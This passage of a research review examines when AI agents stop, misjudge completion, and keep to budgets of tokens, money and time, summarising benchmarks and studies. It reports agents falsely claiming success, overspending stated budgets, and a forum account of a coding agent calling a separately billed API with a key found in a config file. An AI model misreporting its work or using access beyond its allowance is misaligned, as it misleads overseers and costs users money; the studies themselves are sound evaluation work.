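The tags didn't control when these runs ended, and some tasks succeeded despite wrong tags. τ²-bench also has a mode without a customer, in which the agent ends the run by calling a tool named done. In that mode, GPT-4.1 scored zero on 63 of 114 telecom tasks and GPT-5.5 on 30. In one run, a GPT model called done after measuring a connection speed of 27.5 megabits per second, although the task required 200. An agent can also score zero by doing the wrong thing, so not every zero is a premature stop.

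A further test suggests that models may judge completion by their own part of the work rather than by the whole task. Wang and colleagues gave nine models a task with one step still to do. When they removed the tool for that step and said that another system would handle it, false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% of replies. In a follow-up with eight models, each change on its own tended to increase false reports. The researchers point out that a model may read "completed" as meaning that it has nothing left to do. An agent that does the whole job normally runs out of things to do when the task is finished, so having nothing left to do can serve as a sign of completion. That sign becomes unreliable when the agent loses a tool or hands over part of the work.

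### Defining overruns and premature stops

Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, give formal conditions for both errors as part of a system that diagnoses failed runs. They call the first a "termination miss":

$$\exists\, n_f \in N_{\text{output}} : |N_{\text{post}}| > 0 \,\wedge\, \text{continued}(n_f, N_{\text{post}})$$

Here N_output is the set of steps in which the agent gives a final answer, and N_post is the set of its steps after that answer. The function "continued" is true if those later steps contain more reasoning or tool calls. The condition for premature termination is

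$$\neg\, \text{goalMet}\big(\text{output}_{\text{last}},\ \text{endReq}(H)\big)$$

where H is the history of the run and endReq extracts the requirements for ending it, such as a required answer format. The function "goalMet" is true if the last output satisfies them. A language model can evaluate both functions.

These conditions are narrower than "overrun" and "premature stop" in some ways and broader in others. A coding agent that fixes a bug at step 20 and reruns the tests until step 50 has overrun, but this isn't a termination miss if the agent never gives a final answer. Bi and colleagues classify this separately as a step loop, in which a group of steps repeats the previous group without progress. But an agent that notices a mistake in its final answer and goes back to fix it does meet the condition for a termination miss, as does one that finishes early and fills the rest of the time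 the user requested.

The second condition doesn't specify who stopped the run, so it covers runs that the harness cut off at a cap and runs in which the agent rightly gave up because it could not succeed within its budget. It also depends on the agent's output rather than the state of the world, so a message saying that a refund has gone through might satisfy it even if there was no refund.

### How often agents make these errors

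*Diagnosing with Insights* uses 303 failures that the researchers deliberately introduced into successful runs, with roughly equal numbers of each type, so it doesn't show how often these errors occur naturally. But the errors were hard to classify automatically. With GPT-5.1, the diagnosis system included the right type of failure among its answers in about 45% of cases, compared with about 19% when the model was simply asked to judge the whole run. Rates that depend on a language model's classification of whole runs may therefore be unreliable.

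The best-known natural failure rates come from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which studies systems of several language-model agents working together. It develops a taxonomy of failures from 150 runs and applies it to more than 1,600 runs from seven frameworks. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, lists the rates, which appear to be shares of all recorded failures, not of all runs. Agents were unaware that they should stop in 12.4%, stopped too early in 6.2% and repeated steps in 15.7%. These systems therefore seem to have overrun about twice as often as they stopped early, but the figures describe older models and multi-agent software.

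Repeating a step isn't necessarily a failure to stop, since an agent that tries a search again with different words may be making progress. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same taxonomy to newer models and found repeated steps in 71% of Gemini 3 Flash's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) provides more recent evidence about early stops. It covers 9,876 runs on τ²-bench from models including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, of which 1,730 failed. In 616 of the failures, or about 6% of all runs, the agent's closing message said an action had succeeded when it had not. Advani calls this "false success". It overlaps with premature stopping, but also includes cases where the agent did the wrong thing and reported that it had done the right one.

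False success made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can check the state of the service, so the customer is likely to tell the agent if it wrongly declares a repair finished. The three sets also differ in other ways, and Advani notes that establishing the cause would require more environments of this kind. If this explanation is right, the low rate of false success in telecom partly reflects the customer's help rather than the agent's own ability to recognise when a task is finished.

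Advani also analysed failed runs by older models on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps. The agents recorded either success or failure when they finished. In 76% of the failed runs with such a record, the agent had recorded success. That figure excludes another 3,120 runs that ended without a record, as well as agent designs that always recorded success.

Rates of overrunning in the newest models are harder to find. Most benchmarks score only the final result, so an agent that finishes the task and then wastes ten more steps gets full marks unless it breaks something.

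### Loops that nothing is sure to end

The software can also cause an overrun. Hou and colleagues looked for loops that could overrun by analysing the code of agent projects without running it. Their tool traces how a model's reply, a tool result or an error can lead to another model call. It then checks whether any fixed limit covers the whole loop. A limit on an inner loop doesn't count if an outer loop can keep restarting it, and neither does an exit that depends on what the model writes.

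This procedure produced 340 candidates. A language model helped to reduce these to 74, and the researchers confirmed 68 by hand. The most common patterns were as follows:

| Pattern | Confirmed loops |
|---|---|
| Retrying after an error or rejected output | 17 |
| Repeated tool calls | 16 |
| Conversation between agents with no limit on turns | 14 |
| Workflow that returns to an earlier stage | 9 |

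All 68 cases lacked an effective limit, which is a fault in the software whatever the model does. In 23, an exit was also missing. In 26, the model's output determined when the loop ended, so a model that reliably stopped would normally end the loop. In 28, tool results determined whether the loop kept retrying, so even a competent model might be unable to end it.

One planning program asked a model for a plan repeatedly until it could read the reply. It discarded the error messages from failed attempts and neither counted the failures nor limited the retries. When the model in an NVIDIA virtual assistant returned an empty reply, the program added the message "Respond with a real output." to the history and called the model again, also with no limit on retries.

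The 68 are loops that could run forever, not endless runs that the researchers observed. The analysis also can't detect an agent that has a working exit but makes no progress towards it.

The software that runs agents can also keep going after an agent decides to stop, or stop before the agents have finished. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) collected reports of both problems from developers and users of such systems. In AutoGen, the program kept running after the agent receiving a message had stopped. In Flowise, a chain of agents stopped after the first one. Someone reading a log of either run could easily blame the model.

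### Training on nearly identical cases

An agent trained on examples of good stopping may learn only the usual stopping points. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) address this in *CaRT* with pairs of nearly identical histories, where stopping is right in one and wrong in the other.

Their main setting is medical diagnosis. A simulated doctor questions a simulated patient, and after each answer the agent decides whether there is enough information for a diagnosis. To find out when there is, the researchers gave every partial conversation to a separate diagnostic model 50 times and measured how often it was right. They then built the pairs in three steps:

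1. They looked for conversations in which one question and answer raised the diagnostic model's success rate by at least 50 percentage points, and labelled the point just after it "stop".
2. They replaced that last question with a different one, and repeated this until the success rate fell below 30%. They labelled the altered conversation "continue".
3. In the full version of the method, they had GPT-4o write an explanation for each decision, which the agent learned to produce before deciding.

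Both conversations in a pair contain the same number of questions. A rule based only on length gives both the same answer, so it gets exactly one of them right and scores 50%. To do better, the agent has to use what the patient said. In ordinary training data, a length rule can do well because longer conversations are more likely to contain enough information. The pairs separate length from having enough information, just as placing the coin randomly in CoinRun separated the coin from the end of the level.

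However, the researchers also added unpaired examples, taken from earlier parts of conversations and labelled "continue", until 80% of the training set had that label. This brings back some connection between length and stopping. The pairs also can't remove a proxy that differs between the two versions. For instance, if the replacement questions tend to sound less relevant, the agent could learn to recognise that instead of judging whether the diagnosis is clear.

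The tests compared each agent with a rule that stopped after a fixed number of questions, set to match the agent's own average. An agent that had learned only a typical number of questions should do about as well as this rule. The untrained model and one trained on ordinary examples did about as well as their rules, while the agent trained with *CaRT* led to correct diagnoses more often than its rule did. On skin conditions, which were not part of training, the *CaRT* agent's advantage was smaller, and the other two did worse than their rules.

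In three example conversations, the model trained on ordinary examples became more likely to stop as the conversation got longer, regardless of what the patient had revealed. The models trained on pairs became much more likely to stop just when the decisive information appeared. On 102 held-out conversations, made up of originals and their altered versions, the untrained model made the right decision 57% of the time, and a model trained on pairs without explanations did so 85% of the time. Adding explanations lowered accuracy to 66%, although it improved the choice of stopping point in complete conversations. The agent seems to have learned about the stopping condition mostly from the pairs.

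Liu and colleagues also applied the method to mathematical reasoning. On AIME 2025, the trained model solved more problems than the untrained model or one trained on ordinary examples, and used fewer tokens. Without the pairs in its training, one of the two models they trained did worse than stopping at a fixed length. But these pairs are less well controlled than the medical ones. Changing one step of reasoning often had too little effect, so the researchers made the "continue" version by cutting the reasoning off earlier. That version is always shorter, so length could still help the model tell the two apart.

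### Reasoning that continues after the answer

Reasoning models often reach their final answer well before they stop thinking. Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues treat the first appearance of that answer as the best place to stop in *TERMINATOR*. They collected these positions from completed chains of reasoning and used them to train a method that ends reasoning early. The method shortened reasoning by an average of 14% to 55% across four datasets covering mathematics, coding and science, and made responses more than twice as fast.

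In hindsight, stopping at this point doesn't change the model's final answer. While the model is still reasoning, though, the method has to predict whether the model will keep its current answer, regardless of whether that answer is correct. If the model would have kept a wrong answer, the ideal exit just delivers it sooner. The method is therefore a good way to cut unnecessary reasoning, but it can't confirm that a task is complete.

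### Requiring evidence before the stop

*CaRT* and *TERMINATOR* train a model to predict when to stop. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, instead requires the agent to prove that it has finished, a method called evidence-carrying termination. The agent proposes to stop by submitting a certificate that cites the tool results and calculation behind each part of its answer. A separate program checks the certificate against a list of the task's requirements and a record of the tool results. If any check fails, the run continues.

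Suppose the task is to find a company's total sales in March. The certificate has to cite successful tool calls that returned the company's March figures, and the program adds up those figures again to check the total. An agent can't pass by citing April's figures or leaving out a required answer.

The first experiment used 48 invented tasks, each with a correct version and eight faulty ones. The faults included missing answers, data from the wrong date, altered values and references to tool results that didn't exist. On the 36 tasks held back for testing, the verifier accepted all 36 correct versions and none of the 288 faulty ones. The main comparison method, a critic taken from existing agent software, accepted 252 of the faulty versions. A language model that read the whole record accepted only 56, but it also failed to stop on 18 of the 36 correct versions.

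This test favours the verifier because the faults closely match its checks. For example, removing the check for missing answers made it accept all 36 cases with that fault. A second experiment was more realistic because an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash could respond to a refusal by gathering more evidence. Each run allowed up to four decisions and three more tool calls. Starting from unfinished tasks, the agent stopped without adequate support in 0 of 66 runs with the verifier and in 40 of 66 with the critic's full controller.

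The gain in finished work was much smaller. Across runs that started from either finished or unfinished tasks, 97 of 132 ended with a supported answer under the verifier, compared with 92 under the controller. Neither method blocked a stop when the task was already finished. Preventing 40 unsupported stops led to only about five more supported answers, and in most of the other runs the agent presumably ran out of attempts. The verifier also used an average of 0.9 more decisions and about 4,650 more tokens per run.

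### Should the agent's own judgement end the run?

Liu argues that a run shouldn't end just because the agent declares the task finished or gives a plausible answer. Wang and colleagues take a similar but less strict position. They recommend checking a model's progress report against the state of the task wherever the harness can observe that state independently.

The main argument for relying on the agent to judge completion is that many tasks have no finished state that a program can check. A program can check whether a refund exists, but not whether a literature review has covered enough. Even for checkable tasks, somebody has to write the requirements, and a verifier will approve incomplete work if they omit something. Liu acknowledges this, and that the verifier depends on the record of tool results being accurate. *CaRT* shows that models can learn to judge completion better, and the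 newest models in Wang and colleagues' experiment claimed completion too late more often than too early.

A model that wrongly believes it has finished may have no way to discover its mistake. Wang and colleagues took 820 replies in which models had wrongly reported completion and asked the same models directly what stage the task had reached. All 820 answers repeated the error.

Using another language model as the judge doesn't solve this. Advani tested five judges with several prompts and gave them the full task specification. The best configuration scored 0.65 at telling false success from real success, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judges tended to accept a claim of success when the closing message was confident. A simple classifier trained on word patterns in labelled runs scored 0.83 on new tasks, which makes it useful for choosing runs to review but too error-prone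 to be the only check before an agent stops.

The evidence suggests that an outside check is better when a program can observe whether the task is complete, and that there is little alternative to the agent's judgement when it can't. Tasks that a program can check only in part are harder. For example, a coding agent's tests may pass while the bug remains, and a verifier that accepts passing tests as proof of a fix relies on the same proxy as the agent.

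A verifier that only approves or refuses stops also doesn't prevent overruns. If an agent finishes its work but never proposes to stop, the run continues until it hits a cap. Training with such a verifier could even weaken the agent's own stop rule. If a refused proposal adds only one extra turn, the agent can propose to stop after every step until the verifier approves. *CaRT* instead uses outside checks to label the training examples, so after training the agent has to decide when to stop without them.

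## Do agents stay within budgets for tokens, tool calls and money?

An agent can recognise that its task is finished and still have used far more tokens, tool calls or money than the user wanted. To stay within a budget, the agent has to know how much it has used, predict how much the rest of the task will need, and stop when the budget runs out. A harness can keep count and show the agent a running total. Predicting the remaining use is harder for a harness, because it depends on what the agent does next.

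Predicting what a task will cost and stopping at a budget are separate abilities. An agent that has spent $4 of a $5 budget may correctly expect to need $2 more and carry on anyway. Another agent may stop at exactly $5 without knowing what the task will cost.

### Predicting what a task still needs

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested prediction on its own in *BAGEN*. They recorded agents working on tasks, then showed the same model each recording up to a given turn and asked how much more the run would need. The model could answer with a range or "impossible". The prompt included the limits and a summary of the run's usage so far, so the model didn't have to keep count.

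The five models were GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. Each worked in four environments:

- Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, with a limit of 2,500 tokens
- Search-R1, questions that take one or more searches to answer, with a limit of 3,500 tokens
- SWE-bench, real bug reports from software projects, with a limit of 160 turns
- Warehouse, a simulated business with limits on spending, time and storage space

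The correct answer was "impossible" if the run went on to fail or to exceed its limit. For successful runs, the researchers scored the predicted range from a to b against the amount R that the run really went on to use:

$$S = \mathbb{I}(a \le R \le b) \cdot \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{b-a}{R}\right)$$

If the run used another 1,000 tokens, a range of 900 to 1,200 scores 0.7. A range of 500 to 900 scores 0 because it doesn't include 1,000, and a range of 0 to 1,000 scores 0 because it is too wide to be useful.

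The models were too optimistic in all 20 combinations of model and environment. When a predicted range missed the actual value, it was more often too low than too high. On runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. These predictions changed sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

Some of this late recognition may be reasonable, because the label depends on how the run turned out, and a run that eventually failed may have had a good chance of success at the 60% mark. If seven in ten similar-looking runs succeed, "feasible" is the best answer for all ten, including the three that fail. The skew in the ranges is harder to justify, because an unbiased forecaster's ranges would be too high about as often as too low.

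In Warehouse, Lin and colleagues also compared the models with a formula that assumes constant spending. If a run of T turns has used C after k turns, the formula predicts that it will need another

$$\frac{C}{k}\,T - C$$

The models usually predicted storage space better than the formula did, especially early in the run. The formula often predicted total cost as well as the models did, but it had the advantage that every Warehouse run lasts twelve turns, while the number of turns in a bug fix isn't known in advance.

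Models that did well at a task did not always predict its cost well. On Search-R1, Claude Opus 4.7 answered the most questions correctly (75.8%), but its predicted ranges contained the true cost only 23.1% of the time, compared with 36.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best at spotting failing Sokoban runs, but its predicted ranges for Sokoban contained the true cost only 8.8% of the time. The paper reports a correlation of about 0.35 between task success and estimation, but it is inconsistent about which two measures that figure compares.

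### Acting on the word "impossible"

Even a biased forecast can save money. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the harness had ended each run at the model's first "impossible":

| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | Failed runs stopped | Wrong "impossible" answers in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64.1% | 124 of 215 | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.7% | 123 of 221 | 2.8% |
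| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 101 of 183 | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 38.8% | 140 of 306 | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.2% | 62 of 169 | 2.2% |

The rule would have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings are large, although the models recognise failure late, because one "impossible" is enough to end a run, even if the model answers "feasible" at most other turns. On Search-R1 the rule saved almost nothing, because the runs ended before a warning came.

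On Sokoban, training improved a 7-billion-parameter model's judgments of whether a run was feasible much more than its estimates of how much the run would use. Imitating correct answers raised its accuracy at telling feasible runs from impossible ones from 25.5% to about 90%. Its predicted ranges contained the actual amount used 10.5% of the time before training and 47% after imitation followed by reinforcement learning. Training on very wide ranges pushed that figure above 90%, but the middle of the range was then typically off by 170%. Reinforcement learning without the imitation stage failed because the model either answered "impossible" every time or produced answers in an invalid format.

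The same two-stage training gave mixed results on other tasks and models. The predicted ranges contained the true value 78.5% of the time in Warehouse and 56.7% on Search-R1, but those from two other small models trained on Sokoban never did. Lin and colleagues also tested three trained models on a task they had not trained on, and the models earned 17% to 36% of the reward they had earned on their own task. The tasks differ in difficulty, so these percentages are only a rough guide. Still, the models kept to the answer format at least 84% of the time on the new task, so they mainly lost the ability to estimate.

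*BAGEN* tests how well agents estimate their usage, not whether they stay within a budget, so a model could predict its usage correctly and still exceed a budget. The agents worked without a budget constraint, and the estimation questions came afterwards. In the early-stopping calculation, the harness stopped the runs, not the agents.

### Spending under a stated budget

In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether agents obey a budget. They gave agents 765 tasks, each with a budget of 50 and about twenty tools priced at random between 5 and 50 per call. In one condition, the agents saw the prices and their spending so far, but nothing blocked calls that would exceed the budget. GPT-4.1 mini exceeded the budget in 32.8% of tasks and GPT-5 nano, a reasoning model, in 12.4%. When the agents had no information about costs,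 the figures were 65.5% and 75.3%.

The agents clearly behaved differently when shown the costs. But the harness displayed all the numbers, so staying within the budget took only a subtraction before each call. These overruns are therefore failures to stop at the limit rather than counting errors. Liu and colleagues attribute them mainly to repeated retries and unproductive exploration.

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, tested six open models on 500 questions, with one budget for the whole series. The models could request a web search for each question. The total budget was always $10,000, but the price per search varied. At $50, for example, the models could afford 200 searches. The prompt listed the price, the budget, the number of questions answered, and the number of searches made and remaining.

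Most models searched less as the price rose, yet they systematically exceeded the budget. To do so, a model had to keep requesting searches after the number remaining should have reached zero. Wu and colleagues rank the models but don't give numerical violation rates:

- Qwen3-30B-A3B stayed closest to the budget, followed by GPT-OSS-120B.
- Gemma3-27B and the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-30B often exceeded it, even at prices above $50.
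- Llama3.2-3B and Mistral3.1-24B responded only weakly to the price.

In a second version, the prompt didn't display how many searches remained, so the models had to work it out. None of them kept its searches under control, which is what one would expect if the better results had depended on seeing the number.

The models also searched on whichever questions came early, rather than those where a search would help most, when the researchers counted only the searches within the budget. A small classifier reading a model's hidden states usually predicted whether the model needed help better than the model's own statements did. With searches limited to 40% of the questions, letting the classifier choose which questions got one raised Gemma's score from 0.67 to 0.71. As with the automata earlier, a network can contain useful information, here about when it needs help, that doesn't guide its actions.

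### Buying the right thing

In *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026), agents had to choose between cheap and expensive ways of finding an answer. The benchmark has 304 tasks with priced actions. A local search costs 18 units, reading a document 22, a web search 70 and a "deep research" call 260. Cheap searches are enough for 72 of the tasks, while another 115 require a source that only deep research can reach.

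On the 72 easy questions, Claude Sonnet exceeded the budget 74% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 99% of the time. The table below compares these rates with those from the study of randomly priced tools.

| Model | Task and budget | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Easy research questions, 90 units | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet | Easy research questions, 90 units | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Tasks with randomly priced tools, 50 units | 32.8% |
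| GPT-5 nano | Tasks with randomly priced tools, 50 units | 12.4% |

The studies use different tasks and prices, so the table doesn't rank the four models. A violation rate also doesn't measure the size of the overrun. For example, a web search and one document cost 92 units, which exceeds a budget of 90 by only two. The rates don't show what training in capped episodes taught these models, because the researchers tested finished models whose training they did not control.

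To find out whether agents adapt to the size of a budget, *EcoAgent-Bench* also repeated the easy questions with larger ones. Average spending was as follows:

| Model | Budget of 90 | Budget of 240 | Budget of 480 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34 | 62 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet | 122 | 161 | 191 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 116 | 191 | 248 |

All three models spent more when given larger budgets, even though the questions were the same. The budget served more as a hint about how much to spend than as a limit. None of the easy questions needed deep research, but Gemini used it on 1.4% of them with the two smaller budgets and on 19.4% with the largest.

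GPT-5.4 made the opposite mistake on the 115 questions that did need deep research. The necessary steps cost about 322 units. With budgets of 202, 370 and 644 units, GPT-5.4 called the tool zero times, once and three times in total across the 115 questions. It made no tool calls of any kind in 64% to 79% of runs. An agent like this seldom overspends, but it hasn't learned to manage a budget, just as an agent that submits an empty patch hasn't learned when to stop. *EcoAgent-Bench* likewise distinguishes staying within a budget from adapting to it.

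Each model had only one attempt per question at each budget. Four other agents, running in coding tools, completed far more of the tasks. The study did not record which priced actions they chose, so their success doesn't show that they handled money better.

### Sharing an allowance between problems

An agent with several tasks and one budget also has to decide what to leave undone. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave models six problems at a time and a single budget for all of them. In the version with tools, the budget was a number of actions, and the agent could always see how many it had used and how many remained. When none remained, the harness blocked any further actions that counted against the budget but still let the agent submit its answers. Because no agent could exceed the limit, the benchmark measures how well agents divide a budget but can't show whether they would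 stay within one on their own.

The researchers set each model's allowance at 20% or 80% of what it had used without a limit. They then compared its score with an "oracle", the best division of the same allowance that they could find afterwards, given how the model had done on each problem alone. The oracle scored higher in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other. These are the average numbers of programming problems solved out of six, with tools:

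| Model | Agent, 20% allowance | Oracle, 20% | Agent, 80% allowance | Oracle, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.92 | 2.00 | 4.80 | 5.53 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 2.78 | 2.96 | 4.72 | 5.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.24 | 3.56 | 4.52 | 5.08 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.60 | 4.90 | 4.10 | 5.53 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2.02 | 3.90 | 4.06 | 5.06 |
| Hy-3 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.38 | 3.56 |

A model that divided its allowance well in one subject could divide it badly in another. With the 20% allowance, GPT-5.5 almost matched the oracle in programming but solved only 1.80 abstract reasoning problems, while the oracle solved 4.92.

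No agent knows in advance which problems it will solve, so an equal split is a fairer comparison than the oracle. With the 80% allowance and no tools, the equal split did better than the model's own division for three or four of the six models (the paper gives both numbers). But the equal split also benefits from hindsight, because a problem counts as solved if any recorded success would have fitted into one sixth of the allowance.

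The reasons agents fell short of the oracle changed with the size of the allowance. Raters examined problems that the oracle would have solved but the agent, working with tools, missed. With the 20% allowance, agents usually missed these problems because they had used their actions on others, which explained 59% of the misses for Claude Opus 4.8 and 95% for Hy-3. With the 80% allowance, the most common reason for four of the six models was stopping too early, after partial progress, which explained 55% of GPT-5.5's misses and 67% of DeepSeek's.

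Without tools, the models used too much of their allowance on the first problem. The problems were in random order, so each position should have received about a sixth of the allowance on average. With the 20% allowance, the first problem took up between 20.5% and 52.9% of the text that raters could assign to a problem. Every model was less accurate on the last problem than on the first at both allowances.

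The researchers told three agents with tools to look briefly at every problem before taking a second action on any of them. All three improved in programming, with DeepSeek's score rising from 2.60 to 4.10, but the results in mathematics and abstract reasoning were mixed. The researchers suggest that a quick test of some code shows whether more work would help, while a quick look at a mathematics problem often doesn't.

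### What overruns look like in practice

Benchmarks use invented prices. The best source on real losses is *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026), which catalogues reports from the public issue trackers of 21 projects for building agents. Each project had at least 1,000 stars on GitHub and either offered a cost or token limit or had an issue about overspending. Khan searched for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway" and kept 110 reports from 2023 to April 2026. Of these, 63 are confirmed overruns reported by users, and the rest are gaps that maintainers acknowledged, requests for budget features and borderline cases. The largest single loss was about $2,150.

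Khan sorted all 110 reports by cause:

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| Retrying in a loop | 27 |
| Costs that operators could not see or track properly | 22 |
| Context that kept growing | 13 |
| Storage that multiplied costs | 13 |
| No budget feature in the software | 12 |
| Work spreading to several sub-agents | 11 |
| Settings silently dropped on the way to the provider | 6 |
| Images and other media | 6 |

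A second rater agreed well with Khan about the type of report (a kappa of 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but only moderately about the cause (0.44), so the exact counts in the table deserve little weight. The table's ranking of retrying first is more credible, because retrying was also the most common pattern when Hou and colleagues scanned source code for loops without an effective limit.

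The catalogue can't show how common overruns are because Khan searched for them specifically. Khan also checked 20 popular projects chosen without cost-related search terms and found possible cases in 12, but only one person coded that sample. Khan found no case in which something prevented an overrun before a user had paid, but a prevented overrun would rarely lead to a bug report.

The catalogue also provides little evidence about whether agents obey budgets, because many of the reports describe faults in the software around the model. If a framework has no budget feature, for example, the agent may never have been given a budget.

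### Do hard caps make learning unnecessary?

A harness that blocks every call that would exceed the budget protects against a ruinous bill better than a well-trained agent does. In the study of randomly priced tools, every method that enforced the budget kept all runs within it, which neither model managed alone. Whether the agent would stop by itself can still matter if the cap fails to limit spending or if overspending isn't the only problem.

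Many caps let some overspending through. Khan replayed a retry loop through several existing tools with a cap of about half a cent. Two tools that tracked money checked the total only after each call returned, so they allowed one call too many. Avilla's harness overshot its ten-cent limit for the same reason. Step limits did much worse, allowing spending of up to 1,395% of the cap, because they don't account for the price of each step. The percentage would be lower with a larger cap, but people do use step limits as if they were spending limits, and several reports in the catalogue resulted from this.

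A harness can avoid the extra call by checking beforehand, but then it has to estimate the cost without knowing how long the output will be. Khan's tool reserves a cautious estimate, by default four to six times the real cost, and refunds the difference afterwards. If calls cost 50 cents and the tool reserves five times that, it will refuse a call once less than $2.50 is left, even when the remaining money would cover several more. Even a cautious estimate can be too low for reasoning models because, according to Khan, providers bill for hidden reasoning tokens that the limit on output length doesn't cover.

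Sub-agents can also overspend a shared budget by checking it at the same time. If two of them see a balance of $1, each may start an 80-cent call, and together they spend $1.60. When Khan reproduced this situation, a version without proper coordination exceeded the cap in all 30 runs, while three versions that coordinated access to the balance never did.

A limit may also be only an alert, or cover only one of the ways an agent can spend. A post on OpenAI's user forum, *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (2026), describes both problems. In July 2026, the user told ten sessions of the coding agent Codex to keep working until their share of a large job was complete. One session wrote scripts that called OpenAI's separately billed API, using a key from a configuration file in the working folder. The scripts made 1,917 requests in a day, which cost about $453. The user had set a monthly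 spending limit of $600, but it was only an alert, and the bill came to $812.47. Codex's own request log contained none of these calls, because the scripts had made them.

This is one user's report and weak evidence about the agent's behaviour. The user says the agent wrote the scripts after reaching its subscription limit. But in the cited lines, a script appears at the start of the transcript and the limit message at the very end, so they don't establish that order. The agent may have been using the paid API all along, which the instructions hadn't forbidden. Either way, the subscription limit could not cap spending through another account.

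Even when a cap works perfectly, the money already spent can go to waste. If Avilla's agent had been unable to resume after its pause, the user would have paid for research and received no brief. In *R³-Bench*, models without tools were more likely to run out of allowance partway through a problem if it came last. Letting agents hand in answers after the limit helps only if they have answers ready. With the 20% allowance and tools, badly formatted or incomplete submissions still accounted for 27% of DeepSeek's misses.

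How an agent spends its money before reaching the cap matters too. Liu and colleagues compared several ways of enforcing the same budget, and runs that exceeded it earned no credit:

| Method | Solved by GPT-4.1 mini | Solved by GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|
| Prices and spending shown, nothing enforced | 30.9% | 48.5% |
| A search that abandons unaffordable branches | 44.9% | 57.2% |
| A forecast of the remaining cost before each call | 63.8% | 76.0% |

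The two enforced methods in the table never exceeded the budget, yet one solved far more tasks than the other. Before each call, the forecasting method uses separately trained models to simulate the rest of the agent's plan. It estimates the probability ρ that each call will give the agent what it wants, and assumes that the agent will retry until it does. A call with price c then has an expected cost of c/ρ, so a tool that costs 10 and works half the time counts as 20. The method allows the next call if the agent can afford it and

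$$\gamma \sum_k \frac{c_k}{\rho_k} \le B$$

where B is the remaining budget and γ sets how cautious the method is. If the plan is too expensive, the harness blocks the call and shows the agent the forecast so that it can plan again. This used 1.7 times as many tokens as an agent without cost information for GPT-4.1 mini, and 2.4 times as many for GPT-5 nano.

The objection is therefore partly right. The agent doesn't have to learn to predict costs if another model can, and a cap is the better safeguard wherever it covers every way the agent can spend. But the forecasting method assumes the agent is right to finish when it does, so an agent that gives up before buying the evidence it needs, as GPT-5.4 did, would pass all the method's checks.

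## Can agents keep to a time limit or judge how much room is left?

An agent can in principle count the tokens and tool calls it has used, because they appear in its history. Elapsed time isn't recorded automatically, and a language model has no internal clock to measure it. The gap between steps may be a second or, if a test suite is running, an hour. The agent has to infer the time from its context, such as timestamps in a log, or call a tool that reads the clock.

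Counting tokens is a poor substitute for measuring time, because a model's writing speed varies. Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, ran a small open model on one graphics processor and raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56. A 45-second deadline left room for roughly 1,500 tokens at the lower load and 600 at the higher one, and the share of reasoned answers that arrived in time fell from 79.2% to 1.4%. An agent that had learned to answer within 1,500 tokens would start missing the deadline at the higher load, even though its behaviour had not changed.

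### Asking for a full period of work

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether agents can work for as long as a user asks. It used 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, covering science questions, software, computer use and research. The study added one instruction to each task, of the form "Please work on this task for a full 20 minutes", and told the agent to complete the task as well as it could in that time. Each agent attempted every task in three fresh runs, and the requested time typically quadrupled from one run to the next, for example from 1.25 to 5 to 20 minutes. Requests ranged from one minute to 60 hours.

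The researchers removed the benchmarks' own time caps. A hidden cutoff, set at twice the longest time requested for the task, ended only 41 of about 2,000 runs, so the agents nearly always decided when to stop. The agents could read the clock with a tool, but they couldn't see the timer that measured the run.

| Agent | On time | Early | Late | Typical deviation | Increase in runtime for a request 16 times longer |
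|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.18× | 12.1× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.77× | 5.0× |
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.86× | 1.9× |

A run counted as on time if it lasted between 95% and 105% of the requested time. The deviation is the typical factor by which runs missed the requested time. For example, runs of 10 and 40 minutes both miss a 20-minute request by a factor of two.

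The last column comes from what the paper calls the within-task slope. If R is the requested time and T the time the agent took, the slope is the β in

$$\log T = a + \beta \log R$$

where a depends on the task. An agent that always fills the requested time has β = 1, and one that ignores the request has β = 0. Fable's slope was 0.24, so a request 16 times longer made it run $16^{0.24}$, or 1.9, times longer. The slopes for Sol and Astra were 0.58 and 0.90.

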